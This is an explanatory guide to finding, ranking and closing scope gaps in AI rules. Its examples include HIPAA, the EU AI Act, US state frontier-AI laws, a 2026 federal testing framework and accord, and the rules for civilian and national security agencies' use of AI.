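# Organisational scope gaps in AI safety rules: how to find them, test whether activity moves through them, and close them

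## What a scope gap is

Every rule on artificial intelligence (AI) covers some organisations, products and uses and leaves out others. A rule has a scope gap if the risk it addresses is also present among those it leaves out, and no equivalent rule covers them. One organisation may then have to meet strict conditions for an AI system that another can run without meeting them.

Two health products from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are a simple example. ChatGPT for Healthcare is for hospitals and similar organisations, and it ran on GPT-5 models at its launch in early 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches HIPAA-compliant 'ChatGPT for Healthcare' powered by GPT-5 models*. ChatGPT Health is for the public, who can connect their medical records and ask questions about them. HIPAA Journal describes it as part of standard ChatGPT, which ran on the same family of models at the time.

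The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds healthcare providers and insurers ("covered entities") and the contractors that handle records for them ("business associates"). A hospital that buys ChatGPT for Healthcare can sign a business associate agreement with OpenAI, which brings the company under HIPAA duties for the hospital's records. JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* explains that HIPAA does not apply to the consumer product, because no hospital is involved and OpenAI is therefore neither a covered entity nor a business associate. MedCity News (2026) describes the same split at Anthropic. Even in the hospital product, OpenAI's agreement excludes an optional memory feature, and the company tells customers to keep patient information out of it.

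Whether the consumer product sits in a scope gap also depends on US privacy laws other than HIPAA. *Health Care Without the Hospital*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, therefore treats the protections beyond HIPAA separately. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about their data, and Washington State has its own consent law for consumer health data. Users in Washington may have protection comparable to HIPAA's, but those in states with no such law have much less.

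To answer such questions, a reader starts with the rule's scope clause, which sets out whom and what the rule covers, and when, including its definitions and exclusions. The clause divides units into covered and uncovered. A unit is any agency, company, department, product or channel through which someone can run an AI system.

### Models, systems and triggers

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, distinguishes models from systems. Under Recital 97, one of the Act's opening explanatory notes, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission considers that an AI agent (a program that carries out actions as well as answering) will usually count as a system, because it normally has some kind of interface.

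A deployment is a system used in a particular setting, with particular users and permissions. Two deployments of the same model can carry quite different risks. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that AI companies often run "helpful-only" versions of their models in-house, which comply with any request, and sometimes let them execute code on company servers. Customers get neither these versions nor this access. A rule that applies to a model covers every product that uses it, whereas a rule that applies to a system or a deployment has to cover each one separately.

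Most rules also need a trigger, the event that starts a duty. The AI Act has two main triggers, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives their wording. "Placing on the market" is the first supply of a system or model on the EU market for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" is the supply of a system for first use for its provider's intended purpose, either directly to the organisation that will use it or "for own use in the Union".

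The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret "placing on the market" and "putting into service" broadly. A foreign company places a system on the market by offering access online, just as it would by shipping a physical copy. A public authority that builds a tool to predict benefit fraud and then runs it has put that tool into service, although nobody sold anything. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation.

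The trigger determines who carries the duty. For example, the Act's ban on real-time face recognition by police in public places applies only to use, so it binds the police force but does not stop the vendor from selling the system. The only trigger specific to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, is placing on the market. Recital 97 partly compensates for this by saying that a company should also count as having placed its own model on the market if it builds the model into its own system and then markets that system or puts it into service. It makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. How far the Act covers internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model inside the company, remains an open question, according to Pistillo's *Internal Deployment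 in the AI Act* (2025).

### Four lines of scope

Lawmakers usually define the scope of AI rules by who runs the system, for what purpose, through which channel and at what stage. Many rules combine several of these criteria.

Whether HIPAA covers a health record depends on who holds it. Article 2 of the AI Act also begins with a list of actors. The list includes providers, who develop a system or have it developed and supply it under their own name, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. A company that builds a system and then uses it is both. A person who uses the same system for purely personal purposes is not a deployer.

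A rule can cover software used for one purpose but not the same software used for another. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not apply to a shop that infers customers' emotions from their faces, though other duties in the Act may. In the United States, many civilian rules exempt national security systems, which are government information systems used for intelligence, military or related functions.

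A channel is a way to reach a model, such as a phone app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets developers build the model into their own software. In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator had the Chinese company DeepSeek suspend its chatbot there. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores for users with Korean accounts. The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance* reported that people who already had the app could keep using it and anyone could still open the web version. Differences between channels came up again in 2026 with the image tools of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

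The last line is the stage of the work, which can be development, internal use or release. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. In the Commission's example, a town that wants to try face recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival must comply with the Act in full unless it uses one of the Act's special testing regimes. Stage is probably the hardest of the four lines to draw for AI, because a model that writes code for its successor is being used for operational work and development at the same time.

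### Gaps, exclusions, breaches and weak enforcement

People often use "loophole" for four different problems that need different remedies: exclusions, scope gaps, breaches and enforcement failures. An exclusion is a unit or use that a rule leaves out on purpose. It becomes a scope gap only if there is no substitute rule, meaning a different rule that covers the excluded unit and gives comparable protection. A breach or an enforcement failure can happen only where the rule applies. Two of the examples here come from Kwon and Casper's reading of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025.

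| Problem | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | The risk is present, and neither the rule nor an equivalent applies | The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment covers only access outside the developer's custody, so it would miss a model that stays in-house |
| Exclusion with a substitute rule | The lawmaker left the unit out on purpose, and comparable protection exists | The AI Act exempts foreign authorities in police cooperation with the EU, provided adequate safeguards for fundamental rights are in place |
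| Breach | The rule applies and someone breaks it | An employer in the EU uses AI to infer the emotions of its staff, with no medical or safety reason |
| Weak enforcement | The rule applies, but officials cannot readily detect or punish a breach | The bill would oblige developers to hand over code and model weights on request, but officials would not know which purely internal developers to ask |

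The DeepSeek case involved a limited remedy, which an observer could easily mistake for a scope gap between channels. Korean law applied to DeepSeek, and DeepSeek had broken it. Reuters' *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea, data protection agency says* (2025) reported that the company acknowledged failing to take account of some of the regulator's data protection rules. The remedy stopped new downloads of the app but left other means of access, including the website, open. A new scope clause would not have extended the remedy to them.

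Substitute rules take more judgement to assess because they may protect people only partly. The AI Act's exclusion for scientific research permits experiments with subliminal or deceptive techniques that the Act bans elsewhere. The Commission says researchers must still follow data protection law and recognised ethical standards. Data protection law governs the use of volunteers' personal data, but manipulation is a separate risk, so the case that the exclusion is safe rests mainly on ethics review. An auditor would want to know whether one took place.

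### Why gaps arise

Some gaps exist because the lawmaker had no power to go further. The EU can regulate its internal market, but national security remains with the member states, so the AI Act excludes it. Treaty opt-outs also allow Ireland and Denmark to stay outside some of the Act's limits on police use of AI. US states have limited jurisdiction too, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers only frontier models, the most advanced kind, that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

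Bargaining also changes which companies a law binds. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined large developers by their spending on training. After negotiations with the governor, the final law used annual revenue instead.

Other gaps come from older legal categories. HIPAA's list of covered entities reflects the situation in 1996, when the law was passed and doctors and insurers held medical records. Kwon and Casper trace the weak coverage of internal use to product regulation, which assumes that development ends before deployment begins, that harm comes from outside use, and that duties should therefore start at market entry. Those assumptions work well enough for household appliances but fit poorly with a model that its developer uses and keeps modifying for months before any customer sees it.

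Lawmakers also limit the scope of rules for fear of doing harm. A rule that treats every experiment as a deployment would burden ordinary research, while a wide research exemption would encourage companies to label their operations as research. Kwon and Casper accept that both dangers are real but offer no clear boundary that avoids both. The Commission defends the exclusion for early development, arguing that developers need room to experiment so that they can make systems safe before release.

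### Goodhart's boundary problem

A rule can also cause activity to move across its boundary. The economist Charles Goodhart argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that regulation which "actually bites" penalises firms inside the regulated sector relative to those just outside, and so pushes business towards unregulated firms. He and four co-authors developed the argument in an appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* (2009).

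An effective rule stops banks from doing something they would otherwise choose to do, which usually lowers their returns. Substitutes outside the rule's boundary then offer relatively better returns, so customers and funds move there. The regulated banks protect their own business by opening connected operations outside the boundary, as they did before 2007 with off-balance-sheet investment vehicles. In a panic the flow reverses because everyone wants official protection, and the rush back makes the crisis worse.

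The appendix's example of the problem is Britain's "fringe banks", which financed much of the property boom of the early 1970s from outside the official controls. They collapsed with the property market in autumn 1973. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the sounder ones, and the Banking Act 1979 extended the regulatory boundary to all banks. The episode is weaker evidence than it appears that rules move business outside their scope, because the constraints on ordinary banks were, according to the appendix, "only partially regulatory".

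Goodhart and his co-authors thought some boundary will always exist, because regulating nobody would be politically unacceptable and regulating every institution alike would be incompatible with a market economy. They advised placing it where customers cannot easily replace regulated services with unregulated ones. They also thought some movement across it was harmless or even welcome. When foreign banks financed the Canary Wharf office project in London, for example, British bank regulators were relieved that the risk lay elsewhere. According to the appendix, a rule may be ineffective if regulated firms make no attempt to avoid it. Some rules are an exception because they raise profits by giving customers confidence. If a hospital will buy a chatbot only with a HIPAA agreement attached, the supplier has a reason to stay inside the boundary.

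For AI rules, the equivalent of Goodhart's flow is migration, the movement of an activity from a covered unit to an uncovered one because of the rule. The leakage rate is the share of the activity stopped in covered units that the rule causes to reappear in uncovered ones. If a rule ends 100 uses of a tool in covered agencies and causes 30 of them to resume in exempt ones, the rate is 30 per cent. Economists have measured leakage in banking. Kwon and Casper expect AI companies to arrange their work so as to keep the advantages of internal use, but their forecast is based on incentives, not measured movement. A developer already has good reason to run its best model in-house, chiefly to speed up its own research. If it would have done the same without any rule on release, the leakage rate is zero even though the gap exists.

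## How to read a scope clause and list what it leaves out

An auditor has to find a rule's boundary before checking whether activity has moved across it. The rule's list of exclusions shows only part of the boundary, because a definition, a threshold or a trigger can also leave a unit out. The procedure below has five steps.

1. Collect the rule's definitions, triggers, thresholds and exclusions.
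2. List every unit that can run the same system, including contractors, affiliates, resellers and partner agencies.
3. Draw a table with a row for each unit and a column for each rule.
4. Mark each cell "covered", "substitute", "uncovered" or "unclear".
5. Rank the units without full cover by risk, and then by how easily activity could move to them.

### Collecting the rule's terms

The first step requires the final text of the rule, because scope and duties often change late in drafting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the US think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine sets of rules and commitments for frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act at first required developers to have outsiders evaluate their models, and California's S.B. 53 gained a similar duty in July 2025. Lawmakers removed both duties before the bills became law, so an auditor working from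 an earlier draft would record a protection that does not exist.

Definitions of terms such as "large developer" often contain thresholds. US state bills base these on the amount of computation used in training, its cost or the company's revenue. The EU sets a lower computing threshold and can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, so a reader of the EU rules has to check for designations as well as the threshold.

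Exclusions can be specific. US federal guidance on buying large language models, the kind behind chatbots, requires vendors to tell agencies how they built their models. An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq lists some of the guidance's exceptions: certain national security systems, models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences, and models that a contractor uses incidentally for administration. Each exception suggests a unit to look for in the second step, such as an office that has downloaded a free model.

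### Listing the units and marking the cells

For the second step, it helps to start from the system, because a reader who starts from the rule tends to list only the kinds of organisation it names. The useful questions are who can log in to the system, who holds a copy and who can pay someone else to run it. The reader can find most of this in contracts, licences, account lists and company ownership records. A department and its contractor need separate rows even if they do the same work, because different rules may bind them. One office needs two rows if it uses the system in two ways that the rule treats differently.

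"Covered" means that the rule applies to both the unit and its use of the system. "Substitute" means that only a substitute rule applies, and the cell should name that rule. "Uncovered" means that neither the rule nor a substitute applies. "Unclear" means that the text supports two readings or that the reader cannot obtain it. Every mark should have a date and either a clause number or a source.

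### A worked example

Suppose that a company called Alder has trained a model called Heron, which can edit files on a computer network without supervision. The risk is that Heron damages or leaks files and nobody notices in time to stop it. An imaginary country has three rules on the subject:

- The Developer Act applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that offer their own models to customers through their own online service. They must log what the model does there and be able to halt it.
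- The Agency Order imposes the same two duties on national agencies for any AI system that the agency "operates". It excludes pilots of up to 90 days.
- The Council Code requires local councils to log what their automated tools do. It does not require them to be able to halt the tools.

Six units run the model Heron. Alder, with revenue of $2 billion, sells access online, and its engineers also use the model on the company's own code. Birch, a small reseller, runs a licensed copy on its own servers for local businesses. The national tax agency runs a copy to sort taxpayers' files. In busy months, the agency sends some of this work to Cole, a contractor that runs another copy. A city council uses Heron to tidy its planning archive.

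| Unit | Developer Act | Agency Order | Council Code | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's online service | Covered | Substitute: Developer Act | Substitute: Developer Act | None needed |
| Alder's engineers | Uncovered | Uncovered | Uncovered | 2 |
| Birch (reseller) | Uncovered | Uncovered | Uncovered | 3 |
| Tax agency | Substitute: Agency Order | Covered | Substitute: Agency Order | None needed |
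| Cole (contractor) | Uncovered | Unclear | Uncovered | 1 |
| City council | Uncovered | Uncovered | Covered, logging only | 4 |

The table is easiest to read row by row. Alder's online service and the tax agency each have one rule that imposes both duties, so neither has a gap. Alder's engineers have no such rule, because they are not customers. Cole's position depends on whether an agency "operates" a system that its contractor runs. Official guidance or a contract binding Cole to the same duties could settle that. The council must keep a log, so it may find out that Heron has deleted something, but it does not have to be able to stop the model. The Council Code is therefore too weak to substitute for the Agency Order.

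Risk comes first in the ranking because an uncovered unit can do harm even if no activity moves to it. Cole and Alder's engineers both rate high on risk because Cole handles taxpayers' files and the engineers let Heron change the software the company depends on. Cole ranks higher on ease of movement, since the tax agency could send it more work by amending a contract, whereas outsiders cannot move their work to Alder's engineers. Birch is less risky because its files are less sensitive, although Alder's customers could switch to it within days. The council's archive rates low on risk because it has a backup, and low on ease of movement because nobody else can easily send work there.

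At this stage, how easily activity could move through a gap is only a forecast. The ranking also depends on facts that change. Birch would move up if it took on a hospital, and the tax agency would need a second row if it began a 90-day pilot.

### Common reading errors

A reader who checked only the exclusions would miss Birch, because none of the three rules excludes resellers. Birch is outside the Developer Act because of the words "their own models" and "their own online service". Real laws also leave things out without listing them as exclusions. According to CSIS, current US state bills on frontier AI define catastrophic risk by high thresholds, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that might help someone kill ten people can fall below those thresholds. RAISE and S.B. 53 also place duties only on developers. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047,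 would have bound companies that supply computing power too, but the governor vetoed it.

Another error is to treat "unclear" as "covered". This is easy to do when a form has only two boxes, or when a company's lawyers have a plausible but untested reading. If the tax agency assumes that the Agency Order covers Cole, and Cole assumes that it does not, nobody keeps a log. It is safer to rank an unclear cell as if it were uncovered until someone with authority answers the question. A published count of gaps should still list unclear cells separately, or it will overstate the problem.

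People also assume that a substitute rule exists because they expect one. Before writing "substitute", a reader should confirm that the other rule binds this unit, addresses the same risk and is already in force. For example, state law may not require outside testing of a model that escapes federal testing. California and New York require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois's S.B. 315 requires outside review, but the audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

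### The August 2026 testing framework

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework for testing advanced AI models before release. Officials previewed it to companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that participation was voluntary and that the White House had no plans to publish the text. Nolan (2026), also in Fortune, reported that the companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement.

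The fullest account of the framework's scope is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers a model if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The government's review lasts 30 days, during which the developer limits its own employees' access to the model and logs who uses it.

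Attempts to obtain the text have largely failed. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Two weeks later, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models as something the public did not know.

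On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in answer to a narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that this was despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The government's index of those records, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), is still useful for recording scope. One entry is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, so a written text exists. Another 28 are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September about "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials have therefore put at least one model in the covered category, but the index does not show which.

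Accounts also differ on the exemption for open models. A Wall Street Journal headline that August, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, limits it to American models, while Axios describes all open models as exempt. The day after the meeting, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, a Daily Signal article, that officials were considering including open-weight models. That possibility does not change the current mark, but it is a reason to date the mark and check it again.

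If the text is unpublished, even a confident entry should be marked "reported". The entry should also include the reason for any doubt, because a missing text and a disagreement between witnesses need different remedies.

| Model | Basis | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Leading closed model whose developer takes part | Axios, from people briefed on the framework | Reported covered; voluntary |
| Closed model somewhat behind the leaders | No clear definition of "state of the art"; Axios expects many such developers to be left out | Unclear: text unpublished |
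| Closed model in internal use, with no release planned | Officials asked for models close to release, according to Axios | Unclear: text unpublished |
| US open-weight model | Axios and Mitchell agree | Reported uncovered on 5 August 2026; check again |
| Chinese open-weight model | Accounts of the exemption differ | Reported uncovered in practice; wording disputed |

The dispute over the exemption's wording makes little difference to the Chinese models, because a Chinese company that never submits a model avoids the review either way. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that the framework depends on developers' cooperation and was not built for laboratories in adversarial nations.

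American open-weight models matter more, because their developers could take part if officials let them. The agreements that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has made to test models before release might serve as a substitute. A CSIS analysis that runs to June 2026 lists agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nvidia, which Mitchell calls a top US developer of open-weight models, is not on the list. On this evidence, Nvidia's open models fall into a scope gap in government testing before release, if they are capable enough to pose the risk. The gap deserves a high rank for any such model, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

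Few of the people affected can check any of this. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. According to Mitchell, some who did attend felt that officials had given little guidance on how the framework would work. A company in that position can ask the government in writing whether its model is covered, and file the answer, or a note that none came, with the table.

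### The White House Accord

The text of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is public. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) counted fewer than 400 words and four substantive points, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists. Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls on what the models can do, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the work. The controls apply during training as well as deployment, so the Accord covers more stages than a rule that starts at release.

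Its scope by actor is much narrower. Only the signatories have committed themselves, although the wording addresses frontier developers in general. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the chief executives agreed the Accord, but neither company signed, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Adding the CAISI agreements as a second column shows how far the two arrangements overlap.

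| Company | White House Accord | CAISI testing agreement, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Signed | Yes |
| Meta, Nvidia | Signed | None listed |
| Microsoft | Did not sign | Yes |
| Amazon | Did not sign | None listed |

Microsoft's agreement with CAISI lets the government test a model, whereas the Accord's auditor and board committee are meant to check how the company controls its models from training onwards. The agreement is therefore not a full substitute for the Accord, and Microsoft should be listed as uncovered, with a note about the testing. On this evidence, Amazon has neither arrangement, though state laws may bind both companies.

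The entry for xAI shows why the second step includes affiliates. Elon Musk signed as the founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The White House's December list of participants names SpaceX. An auditor should record which company's board will appoint the oversight committee and whether the commitment covers AI work elsewhere in the group.

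The December update came from a meeting between the six companies and the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The update sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. It also added no companies, so Microsoft and Amazon keep the same marks as in September.

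A reader should record the Accord's legal force separately from its scope. The commitments are voluntary, the text sets no penalties, and Trump described the Accord as "morally binding". "Covered" in the Accord's column therefore means a company has made a public promise. The Accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. If Congress did so, it would have to define who is covered instead of relying on the six signatures, and choose between thresholds of computation, cost and revenue, as the states have done.

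## United States: civilian, military and intelligence agencies

The US government has no single rule for its own use of AI. A civilian office must test and document a tool that affects people's rights, while an intelligence office in the same department can use the same tool under quite different requirements. Four documents set most of the boundaries between these rules.

The main rule for civilian agencies is Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Separate OMB instructions require agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, covers the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Directive 3000.09 is the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. Newer documents often call the department the Department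 of War, a secondary name it has used since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

| Unit and use | M-25-21 minimum practices | Public inventory | NSPM-11 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency, ordinary system | Covered | Covered | Only if the agency has a national security role | Not bound |
| Homeland Security border office, ordinary system | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not bound |
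| Defense Department, ordinary system | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Weapons only |
| National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Weapons only |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Not bound |
| Any agency, AI inside a national security system | Excluded | Excluded | Covered | Defense Department weapons only |
| National laboratory run by a contractor | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not bound |

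"Covered" in the NSPM-11 column means that general principles apply. The memorandum left the detailed duties to later policies.

### The civilian rule

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) applies to nearly every executive branch agency, including independent regulators. Its definition of "agency" omits a few bodies, among them government-owned laboratories that contractors operate, such as the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. But the memorandum also covers AI that others develop or use "on behalf of" an agency, so it may or may not cover a laboratory working for the Department of Energy. This is why the entry in the table is "unclear".

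The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact, with or without human oversight, if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter the country. An official can rebut the presumption for a particular use, but only in writing.

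Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses:

1. Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions.
2. Write an impact assessment and have someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system review it.
3. Monitor the system for poor performance and harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Keep suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
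6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Offer users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. The memorandum exempts small, short pilots if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and the agency applies the practices where it can. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days.

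The memorandum does not apply to AI while an agency is using it as part of a national security system. According to a footnote, other policies govern those systems, such as the Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles and Directive 3000.09. A second exemption covers the 18 elements of the intelligence community, which include the CIA, the NSA and small offices in civilian departments. They do not have to follow the minimum practices on any system, though OMB encourages them to.

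The public inventory has matching exclusions. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, agencies leave out AI in national security systems and AI used within the intelligence community. The Defense Department also does not have to submit an inventory. It must still apply the minimum practices to AI outside national security systems, such as a tool that helps a military hospital diagnose patients, and it must report and publish its waivers. The public can therefore learn when the department waives a safeguard for a medical tool, but has no inventory of the tools that comply.

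In other agencies, a use may be missing from the public inventory without being exempt. An agency can withhold an entry if disclosure law allows it, though not merely to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation of the law. If it withholds a use for which it has waived a safeguard, it must still publish the number of such uses and the number of requirements waived for each. An auditor should therefore compare the inventory with the waiver totals. Research is easier to trace because the inventory excludes less of it than M-25-21 does. A research system must appear in the inventory if it already influences decisions about individuals or has an approved agreement for transfer into operations.

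### What makes a system a national security system

The definition is in the federal law on information security, at section 3552(b)(6) of title 44 of the US Code. An information system qualifies if an agency, or a contractor on its behalf, uses it in any of these ways:

- for intelligence activities
- for code-making and code-breaking related to national security
- for command and control of military forces
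- as an integral part of a weapon
- for work critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission
- under procedures that protect classified information at all times.

The law exempts routine administration, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, from the "critical" criterion. An army payroll program therefore does not count as a national security system merely because soldiers depend on it for their wages. It can still count as one if it always operates under procedures for classified information, because the exemption does not cover that criterion.

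The criteria apply regardless of which agency runs the system, and HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* notes that civilian agencies run national security systems too. The criteria also don't depend on how the AI affects people. If an agency moves a high-impact tool from an ordinary network to one that always handles classified information, M-25-21 no longer applies, even if the tool and the decisions stay the same. The agency that runs a system normally decides whether it meets the definition, so an auditor should ask for the written determination, its date and the criterion the agency relied on. A determination made shortly after an adverse test result or a request for an impact assessment deserves a closer look.

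For cybersecurity, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) gives national security systems their own requirements, which are at least as strict as those for other federal systems. NSPM-11 requires less for AI governance. The policy for national security systems should "maximize consistency" with civilian rules such as M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate".

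### One tool in two offices at Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security contains both civilian and intelligence offices. Suppose it buys a tool called Sextant, which uses travel records and public social media posts to give each foreign visitor a risk score. Customs and Border Protection uses the score on an ordinary network as a principal basis for deciding whom to admit. The Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which belongs to the intelligence community, uses Sextant to choose travellers for its analysts to study.

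The border agency's use of Sextant falls into a category that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact. The agency must test the tool, assess its effects, monitor its errors and, where appropriate, offer refused travellers a human review. The department must also list the use in the inventory it sends to OMB.

The intelligence office has none of these duties. It is exempt from the minimum practices as part of the intelligence community, and its copy of Sextant is probably a national security system anyway, because the office uses it for intelligence activities. The office has its own rules, including guidelines approved by the Attorney General on collecting, keeping and sharing information about Americans. Those guidelines protect privacy but do not require anyone to check how often Sextant wrongly labels a traveller as dangerous.

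The case is harder if the intelligence office sends its scores to the border agency. A border officer may then refuse entry because of a score from a system outside M-25-21. The border agency is arguably "using" the AI, since the output is a principal basis for its decision. It could reply that it uses an intelligence report and that another office runs the AI. An auditor who checks only where the department has installed Sextant would miss this flow of scores, because no software has moved. An auditor who finds it should mark it "unclear" and ask the department's chief AI officer for a written answer.

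### NSM-25: the first rule for the excluded space

For 19 months from October 2024, a presidential framework covered much of what the civilian rules left out. President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) traces it to Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required national security officials to prepare it. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, but NSM-25 remained in force until June 2026.

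The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* set general policy, and a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security, contained the detailed duties. The framework applied to AI used as a component of a national security system, so it began where the civilian rule stopped. It prohibited some uses outright, including:

- tracking people solely because they exercise constitutional rights
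- inferring a person's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- making the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry to the country
- estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
- removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

The framework also had its own list of high-impact uses and minimum practices for them. At Homeland Security, it would have let Sextant, running on a classified network, advise on admissions but not make the final decision.

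### NSPM-11 compared with NSM-25

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which on its ordinary meaning includes the framework.

| Duty | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | A detailed list | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
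| High-impact uses | Listed uses, with minimum practices including risk assessment and human oversight | No list; a later policy is to set requirements |
| Testing | Required for high-impact uses | Required across national security agencies; common methods due within 120 days |
| Internal inventory | Annual list of high-impact uses | None specified; the later policy must include reporting requirements |
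| Who answers for compliance | Agency heads, with chief AI officers and governance boards | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
| Nuclear weapons | Human must stay in the loop | No provision in the public text |
| Autonomous weapons | Left to Directive 3000.09 | Directive 3000.09 to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year |

NSPM-11 is broader because its testing requirement is not limited to a list of high-impact uses and because it applies to the whole "national security enterprise". That enterprise consists of the Defense Department, the intelligence community and any other agency that uses national security systems or "otherwise" serves a national security role. A border agency's tool on an ordinary network can therefore come under both NSPM-11 and M-25-21.

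The new prohibitions are much less specific. A ban on "unlawful" surveillance adds little to the law that already prohibits it. Some of the framework's prohibitions also covered only "unlawful" conduct, but others set limits that an official could apply without first settling a legal dispute. One example is the rule on inferring religion from biometric data, which has no equivalent in NSPM-11.

NSPM-11 also created a timing problem, because it ended the old framework at once but allowed 90 days for the new policy on AI in national security systems. The Committee on National Security Systems, a body of officials from several agencies, was to write that policy with OMB by 3 September 2026. The update of Directive 3000.09 and a classified annex were due the same day. In the meantime, agencies' own policies could still apply, since NSPM-11 requires agency heads to revise them after the new guidance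 appears. But an agency may have treated its policy as "associated guidance" and dropped it, so readers who rely on such a policy should check that it is still in force.

There is no clear public sign that either the governance policy or the updated directive has been issued. Officials may still have met the deadline, because NSPM-11 does not require them to publish either document. An auditor without access to classified material should enter "covered by NSPM-11's principles; detailed policy unclear", with the date.

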